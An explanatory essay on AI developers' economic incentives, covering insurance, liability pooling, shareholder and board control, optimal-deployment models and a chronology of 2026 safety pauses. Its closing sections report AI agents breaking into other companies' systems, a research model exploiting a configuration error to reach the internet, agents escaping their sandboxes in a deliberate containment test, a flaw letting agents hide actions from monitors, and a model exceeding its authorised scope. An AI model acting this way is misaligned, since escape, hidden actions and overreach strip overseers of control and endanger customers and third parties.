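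Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available to pay for harm, in addition to the developer's own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, she expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a premium of $5,000, so she faces more of the expected harm when she decides whether to go ahead.

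Whether insurance makes her more or less careful depends on what the insurer can see. If it can observe her precautions and adjust the premium, she gains five times as much from reducing the risk as she did without insurance. If it can't, her premium stays the same however she behaves, and the insurance makes her less careful. An insurer of AI developers could check whether a developer had installed a security system, but would find it much harder to check whether managers listened to their safety staff.

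Insurers also have too little money to cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of liability and property cover. If the developer in the earlier example bought that much, the money available would cover 10.2 per cent of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster, up from 10 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic already have enough money to pay a $20 billion claim without insurance. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

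He still favours compulsory insurance, because insurers can inspect a developer, set conditions and refuse to cover it. His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for nuclear power. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges safer ones less. The wider evidence is mixed. Studies of pollution insurance find that it sometimes makes small, frequent spills more common but reduces rare, large ones, such as leaks from storage tanks.

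Insurers often have weak reasons to prevent harm. If one pays for research that makes its customers safer, a competitor that didn't can offer those customers a lower price. A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid blame, for instance by keeping records out of court, as some cyber insurers have done. When a risk is new, insurers tend to sell small policies and learn from the claims what the risk costs. They cannot learn about catastrophes this way, so they usually refuse to cover them. After the September 11 attacks, affordable terrorism insurance disappeared until the US government intervened.

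AI insurance has followed this pattern. Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now include deepfake fraud. Other insurers are moving to exclude AI losses, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Trout expects almost every existing policy to exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave many of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers uncovered.

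A law requiring every AI company to carry ordinary insurance would change little. If the requirement were about $100 million, Trout expects that insurers would sell policies full of exclusions and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially sound insurer that isn't its subsidiary. He thinks ordinary insurers would refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would make insurers form a joint insurer.

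The premium would hardly slow developers down. Even if it came to 20 per cent of a $2 billion policy, the $400 million would be about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate it earned in the first nine months of 2026. The insurer's power would come from the conditions it attached to the policy. It would probably be the only insurer, so it could impose them on every developer at once, and none would fall behind its rivals by complying. If the conditions limited the pace of deployment, they would be the kind of common rule that the racing models support.

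But the members of a mutual could also agree on lax conditions. Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer may want standards to stay low if courts judge negligence by what the industry usually does, so he recommends strict liability. He works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in the outcome, although the company did not fund the research.

Weil prefers insurers to auditors because an auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The White House Accord has this weakness because each company hires its own auditor. An insurer loses money if it misjudges an ordinary risk, but Weil concedes that this incentive fails for extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer too. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and keep public supervision for the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

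### Putting the state behind the developer

Nuclear power already has a system for sharing losses that no single company could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, and the American fund would cover less than a tenth of an accident that size.

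Weil suggests a version for AI, in which every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. Suppose there are five, each worth $1 trillion, and one causes $3 trillion of harm. It would lose everything, and the other four would pay $500 billion each, so the companies would have a reason to watch one another. The order of payment matters, because if all five split every bill equally, a $500 billion accident would cost the company responsible only $100 billion, and it would have less reason to be careful than it does now. Even together, the five companies could pay only half of a $10 trillion loss.

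A government promise to cover the losses a developer can't pay removes none of the developer's reasons to take risks if the promise is free. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government make developers buy this protection at a price based on the risk they pose. A developer with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pay $50 billion a year. If it cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points, its fee would fall by $10 billion, the same amount as the expected harm to the rest of the world. Because the developer pays in advance, the fee would give it a reason to reduce even the risk of human extinction.

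In principle this solves the judgment-proof problem completely, but somebody has to measure the hazard. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that prove more common than the group predicted. This can encourage honest answers, but it can't provide knowledge that none of the experts have. Developers would also have a strong incentive to influence which experts the government asked, because $10 billion a year would depend on each tenth of a point.

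In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The price of the bonds would give an outside estimate of the danger. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point out that the event specified in such a bond may not match the losses people suffer. The price would also leave out the risk of extinction, because investors would have no use for the money afterward.

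### Who loses with the company

If none of these repairs is in place, a developer's caution depends on what its owners and managers themselves stand to lose. Suppose a release would raise the value of a $1 trillion developer by 5 per cent. A catastrophe after the release would make the developer's shares worthless, cost other listed companies $4 trillion and cost everyone else $5 trillion. Suppose also that people who buy the shares after the release ignore the danger. The table gives the highest chance of catastrophe at which each party would still gain money on average from the release.

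| Who decides | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Venture fund that sells all its shares after the rise | No limit |
| Employee who sells half her shares after the rise | 9.5% |
| Founder who keeps every share | 4.8% |
| Investor who owns the same fraction of every listed company | 1.0% |
| Everyone together, leaving out customers' gains | 0.5% |

Selling early pays only because the buyers overlook the danger. If they understood it, the price would rise by less, so the seller would bear the expected loss immediately.

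Venture investors may favour bold plans even before they sell. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups. If every start-up follows a cautious plan that returns $15 million, the fund receives $150 million. If each follows a bold plan with a 10 per cent chance of returning $200 million, the fund receives $200 million on average. It prefers the bold plan, although about nine of the ten companies will probably fail. A founder, who has only one company, may prefer the cautious plan. Venture funds also typically last about ten years, so their managers eventually have to sell their stake in a company, however promising its distant future looks.

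Employees fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares on the first day of trading, well before the founders could. OpenAI is still private, but in October 2025 it let current and former employees sell about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. An employee who has already made enough money to retire has less to lose if the company fails and can more easily afford to resign in protest.

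Diversified shareholders, such as large pension funds, come closest to having what Olson called an encompassing interest. They own part of almost every company that a catastrophe would damage, and they gain nothing when one developer takes business from another. If $30 billion of the $50 billion rise in the example came from rivals, these shareholders would gain from only the remaining $20 billion, and the highest risk acceptable to them would fall from 1 to 0.4 per cent. They should therefore welcome an agreement to slow down. But their financial losses would still leave out most of the harm to people, because deaths affect a portfolio only through lost profits.

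Diversified shareholders have little control over these firms. Anthropic's founders hold a bare majority of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, though he owns roughly an eighth of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Diversified investors could sell their shares or press for new laws, but index funds have to hold whatever is in their index, and a fund that campaigns for safety pays the whole cost while every other investor shares the benefit.

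### Why a person might accept the danger

AI Impacts argues that people who fear extinction may still choose to deploy AI. This holds only if they can expect to enjoy the benefit before any extinction, and if they do not value humanity's survival vastly more than everything else they want.

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares, and a release would raise their value by $500,000 but add a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction. American transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, based on what people give up to avoid small risks. By that measure, the risk to her own life costs her $13,000. If she values the lives of her partner and two children as highly as her own, the cost is $52,000. If she also values the rest of humanity as much as 20 more such lives, it is $312,000. That is still less than the $500,000 she gains, although the release would kill about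 8 million people on average.

Competition makes the release more attractive. If the employee thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would soon create the same danger anyway, her release adds only a fifth as much risk, and the cost to her falls to about $62,000.

The main objection is that this reasoning works for small risks and ordinary fortunes, but the people in charge are very rich and some of them think the risk is large. A founder with $10 billion would gain little from another $500 million, and might well pay $1 billion to avoid a 1 per cent chance that she and her family would die. At that rate, a release that earned her $500 million would be worthwhile only if it added less than half a percentage point of risk. But Trout notes that in 2023 Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. If he expected to be alive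 during the period of danger, money alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for his decision to build such systems.

He and others like him may think that their own company adds very little to the danger, or that it makes the world safer. They may also underestimate the risk of what they are about to release. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry full of start-ups, and competition tends to select for it. If five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will release it. The AI Impacts argument therefore explains the behaviour of employees, investors and customers better than that of founders. Those groups still matter, because a founder who wants to slow down needs their support.

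### Who can stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual legal structures to protect decisions that cost shareholders money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes this purpose and suggests that some investors might value the shares less because of it.

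This status permits caution but does little to compel it. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, not the people the company endangers. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least $2 million of shares or 2 per cent of the total, whichever is less. Courts also defer to directors who have no personal conflict of interest and have made an informed decision. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up the status by May 2024.

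Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic, elect most of the company's directors, and in 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The trust cannot forbid a release itself, but a majority of directors can, and they can also dismiss the chief executive. The trust's directors are not publicly known to have overruled management on a release. Amodei himself announced the training delay of November 2026, so the delay does not show what the directors would do if he wanted to go ahead.

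Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision still applies, the founders could block such a change by voting together. The trust's independence from ordinary investors would then depend partly on the founders, whom it is supposed to be able to overrule.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells the models, and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to halt a release, and the company's directors must disregard shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. These powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees. But the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so its wealth depends on the company's success, and at that time nearly all of its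 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but if managers made that decision themselves, it does not show that the committee would overrule them.

The board of the foundation's non-profit predecessor confronted management once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. It said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without those employees. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal had put that sale in doubt. They also had other reasons to support him, including loyalty, and the dispute was not about a particular release.

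## How fast would deployment go if everyone's losses counted?

The people who can approve or stop a release bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, but they also receive only part of the gain from deployment. If an AI system helps cure a disease, the patients benefit far more than the shareholders. Judging whether a developer's incentive to deploy is too strong therefore requires comparing it with the pace someone would choose if they counted everyone's gains and losses. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such benchmarks, ranging from some that imply stopping a dangerous AI at once to others that imply launching one that is more likely than not to kill everyone.

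### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that raises their income by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing human extinction. By the usual American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore adds 10 per cent to consumption, while the 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is larger, so they should keep running the AI. As they grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

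How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies their income by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with income up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The result also depends on the size of the hazard. At 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is still 10 per cent, so people should never start under either assumption.

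In a second version, people take the whole risk when they adopt the AI, which may also lengthen their lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Income becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and lives become twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last doubling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
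| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite income is worth little risk. Longer lives can justify more risk because they directly offset the years that people might lose to extinction. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on a very large medical advance, since Jones assumes that AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

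The calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of everyone dying much worse. He also notes that the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich and so should accept more risk, which means no single answer suits everyone.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly output per head of about $85,000. His main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years and that safety spending can remove at most half of it. He concludes that people should spend 15.8 per cent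 of GDP on safety in each of those years, or 29.5 per cent if they also give some weight to one future generation. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best share averages 8.1 per cent but is zero in a third of cases, where the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would halve the avoidable risk. That reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 to each person. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but safety spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the benefit about tenfold.

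A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. The whole country should be willing to pay about $2.9 trillion for that reduction, while a developer worth $1 trillion that counted only its own loss would pay at most $850 million. Jones considers the external costs of AI developers' decisions huge and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

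### Waiting to see whether the harm appears

In Jones's first paper, people must either take the risk now or give up the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let them wait and learn. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may turn out to be harmful. Each part of the economy can adopt it at a different time, and if the harm appears, some adopters can no longer give it up. Schools, for example, might come to depend on language models before anyone discovers that the models damage learning.

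Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage, and speed up only once people are fairly sure it is safe.

A hypothetical industry illustrates the timing. It produces $100 billion a year with the old technology and would produce $120 billion with the new one, rising by 2 per cent a year. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the harm has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year. Once it appears, it does damage worth twice the industry's output for as long as the industry uses the technology, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the industry cannot switch back. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the industry should wait about 6.7 years before adopting the new technology.

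If the technology improved by 4 per cent a year, the industry should wait longer, about 10.4 years, even though a better technology seems worth adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so fast growth makes a mistake more harmful. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, and a delay of a few years loses little of that value.

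Private firms adopt too fast in this model if they bear only part of the damage. In the example, a firm that expected to bear less than half of it would adopt immediately. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with one of the most harmful uses because it is profitable. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both the speed and the order of adoption. If governments cannot set taxes this precisely, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

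### Learning by deploying

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and argues that the case for delay depends on it. If people can learn about a harm only through use, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

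His model has two periods. In the following example, full adoption brings $100 billion of benefits per period, but a harmful technology also does $400 billion of damage. The chance that people notice the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. A dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents in the first.

If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, full adoption loses an expected $20 billion in the first period. But by the second period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If they can withdraw it, they keep it only when it is safe, which is worth an expected $63 billion today. Adopting everywhere at once is then the best policy. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt in the first period under this and two other assumptions.

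| Chance that the technology is harmful | Use reveals harm, and people can withdraw it | Use reveals harm, but people cannot withdraw it | Tests reveal harm without use, but people cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | 69% | None |
| 27% | All | 45% | None |
| 30% | All | None | None |

Developers make a similar argument for releasing models gradually. OpenAI, which calls its approach iterative deployment, argues that releasing steadily stronger models lets it find faults while the stakes are low and gives the public and governments time to adapt.

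The argument is reasonable for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. People would survive these harms, notice them and be able to respond. The argument does not extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

Even for lesser harms, a small release may teach nearly as much as a large one. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, 30,000 tasks give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running another 30 million tasks before fixing the fault would repeat the mistake about 3,000 times and teach little more. A small release would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a billion tasks. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it would take about three billion tasks, and if the mistake is catastrophic, people would discover it when the catastrophe happened.

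Developers learn more from a wider release when the new users do different things with the system. A model that programmers have used safely may still fail in a hospital or help a criminal who thinks of something the testers did not. But unless somebody looks for these failures and is willing to act on them, a larger release only exposes more people to the risk. Developers can learn some lessons without any customers, such as those from the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

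### Hurrying through a dangerous period

There may be a reason to go faster even if no one learns anything from deployment. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell think humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on preventing them. According to Jones, they suggest that speeding up growth may be best because it would get humanity through this period sooner.

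Faster growth can reduce the total risk if the danger depends on how long people remain at a perilous level of technology. If the risk of catastrophe at that level is 2 per cent a year, the total risk is 33 per cent over 20 years but 18 per cent over ten. Growth also helps by making people richer, and therefore willing to pay more to protect their lives.

The argument for moving faster fails if the danger comes from each advance. If reaching safety takes ten advances and each has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 34 per cent at any speed. If haste raises the risk of each advance to 6 per cent, the total becomes 46 per cent. AI probably carries both a risk that builds up over time from running models and a risk from each step in building stronger ones. The argument also assumes that AI will eventually become safe. If stronger AI will remain dangerous, reaching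 it sooner only means being exposed to the danger for longer.

### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI much more capable than any human might learn to prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares launching such a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI kept their death rate as low as that of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 more years. On those figures, launching at once would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

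That result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. It also depends on AI stopping people from ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent even without discounting.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching while safety researchers reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance of one by about 2 points. The best delay is therefore about eight months, but it rises to more than nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

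Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for other work. Including them would make the best delay much longer if they would get the benefits of superintelligence whether it came early or late. If future people had ten times as many years of life at stake as everyone now living, the best delay in the case with a starting risk of 20 per cent would grow from eight months to about 28 years.

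Giving weight to the future does not always favour caution. When Jones discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk falls in the cases where AI does not lengthen lives, but it rises above 90 per cent in the cases where it does, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people who refuse the gamble lose those longer lives for ever. If they could get the same medicine later at lower risk, future people would mostly want them to wait.

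Bostrom wants developers to pause between building a superintelligence and launching it. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the first months after it is built, when researchers can study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. In most of his scenarios with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause lasts between 3.6 months and 1.3 years. Ideally, developers would launch early if the system kept passing its tests and pause longer if it failed them.

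He is more doubtful about earlier or badly designed pauses. Developers in less careful countries might carry on in secret. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI could advance in one dangerous leap when it ended, giving people less chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

### When would a profit-seeking firm be too slow?

Economists who study innovation usually worry that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly, as Gans points out. A firm that invents something useful has to share the benefit with customers and imitators. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War.

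Whether a developer moves too fast or too slowly depends on how its share of the gains compares with its share of the losses. The patient firm in the earlier example would bear 7 per cent of the total loss from a $10 trillion disaster. If it received only 2 per cent of the total gain, it would stop expanding deployment too soon. If the disaster were extinction, a developer's share of the loss would be much smaller. At $10 million each, the lives of Americans alone are worth about $3,400 trillion, so a developer worth $1 trillion would bear at most 0.03 per cent of the loss. It would deploy too widely unless its share of the gain were even smaller.

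The same company can therefore be too cautious about ordinary accidents, for which it expects to pay in full, and too bold about the largest ones. Liability may make the excess caution worse. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Competition has the opposite effect, because profit taken from rivals gives a developer a reason to hurry but does not benefit society.

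A firm could also deploy too slowly because it doesn't capture all the benefits of what it learns. If its release revealed a fault that its rivals' systems shared, the rivals and the public would benefit without compensating it. The firm might therefore release a system too narrowly even when it could safely withdraw it. It would have even less reason to publish what it learned, so a rule requiring developers to report failures could help more than a subsidy for wider release.

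The strongest argument that firms are too slow is that AI might let people live much longer. People would gain far more from a cure for ageing than any company could charge them, so a developer might invest too little in finding one. This is a reason to develop medicine faster, but a company can earn money much sooner by releasing agents that write software.

Bostrom's late pause is even less likely to appeal to a profit-seeking firm, because each month of delay postpones the revenue from a finished system. He suggests that a developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. But the pauses he recommends last from a few months to more than a year, and a leading model now stays ahead for only about seven weeks.

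## What have developers done when safety and revenue conflicted?

Since early 2025, the leading AI developers have sometimes cut safety work short to release a model sooner, and at other times given up sales or speed to make one safer. Most pauses came in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The table lists the main episodes up to December 2026. Developers rarely quantify their losses from a delay, so the last column gives only the likely kind of loss.

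| Date | What the developer did | Reason it gave | Likely commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported April 2025 | OpenAI cut some safety testing from months to days | Automated tests were quicker | None, since it could release sooner |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards | A lone pause could help less careful developers | None at the time |
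| February to June 2026 | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About four months of wider sales and part of its lead |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Weak containment of agents, and the hacking ability of its Astra model | A release delayed by a few weeks |
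| August 2026 | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment | Slower work on later models |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical for cyber risk, with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Stronger safeguards | Some sales to security customers |
| Disclosed September 2026 | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Probably small for a company that lives on advertising |
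| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days of development |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks | One or two months without an upgrade |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | At least six weeks of its position in the race |

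### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. The company replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests that a program can run, but it helps little with dangers that people find only after weeks of trying.

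Other developers were late to publish their safety findings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the results before people start using the model, though it doesn't prove that the testing was late.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed its standard for protecting the weights of such models to exclude theft by some of its own employees. The change made it easier for Anthropic to meet its own standard by the release date.

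OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause, and Google's made its precautions depend partly on what other developers did. These clauses follow the logic of Tan's race, where a rival will create the danger anyway. But if each careless release adds to the danger, the clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for all of them.

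Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It therefore remained willing to pause mainly when it had the least to lose by pausing.

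### The model that Anthropic held back

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

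This is the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue before an accident forces it to, because the hold began months before the break-ins became public. A leading model usually stays ahead for less than two months, so four months would normally give a rival time to catch up. But Amodei gave his estimate of the cost while defending the company, and nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic could also charge the selected customers, so it did not give up all the revenue.

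### Two pauses and a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, it stopped certain frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened the barriers around its training systems. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls but kept larger reinforcement learning runs paused for longer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model acts during training and can do damage before its release.

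OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. An accident and a rule written in advance therefore both favoured a pause, and it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

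OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, after preparing for that rating for nearly four weeks, and began releasing the model on 3 September. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to give more users access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without making misuse too easy, according to Fortune (2026). The rule therefore affected when and how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent its release.

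OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $40 billion in mid-August to about $50 billion at the end of September. If Astra produced the whole increase, each week of delaying its release cost about $190 million, and a three-week delay cost nearly $600 million. The true cost was probably lower, because sales were already growing and OpenAI was turning away some new customers for lack of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service so that it could keep serving existing ones.

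The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

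Outsiders could not confirm that 11 days had been enough. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

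OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The decision was costly for a company that needed growth and was seeking money from investors. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so its customers did not wait long for an upgrade. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to withhold the model, even if it gave no weight to catastrophe, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may delete a customer's files or spend the customer's money.

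### Calls for everyone to slow down

During these pauses, employees of several developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports 1,224 signatories and notes that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The letter, which some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed, describes companies as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

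Developers had not formally agreed to slow down, but the frontier was quiet enough by mid-August that Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. In September, Altman raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause at an OpenAI staff meeting. Bloomberg reported his remarks the day before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

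Amodei's proposal had three stages. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate their pace, and governments would eventually seek some coordination with China. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a common slowdown and citing Meta's delay of its Muse model.

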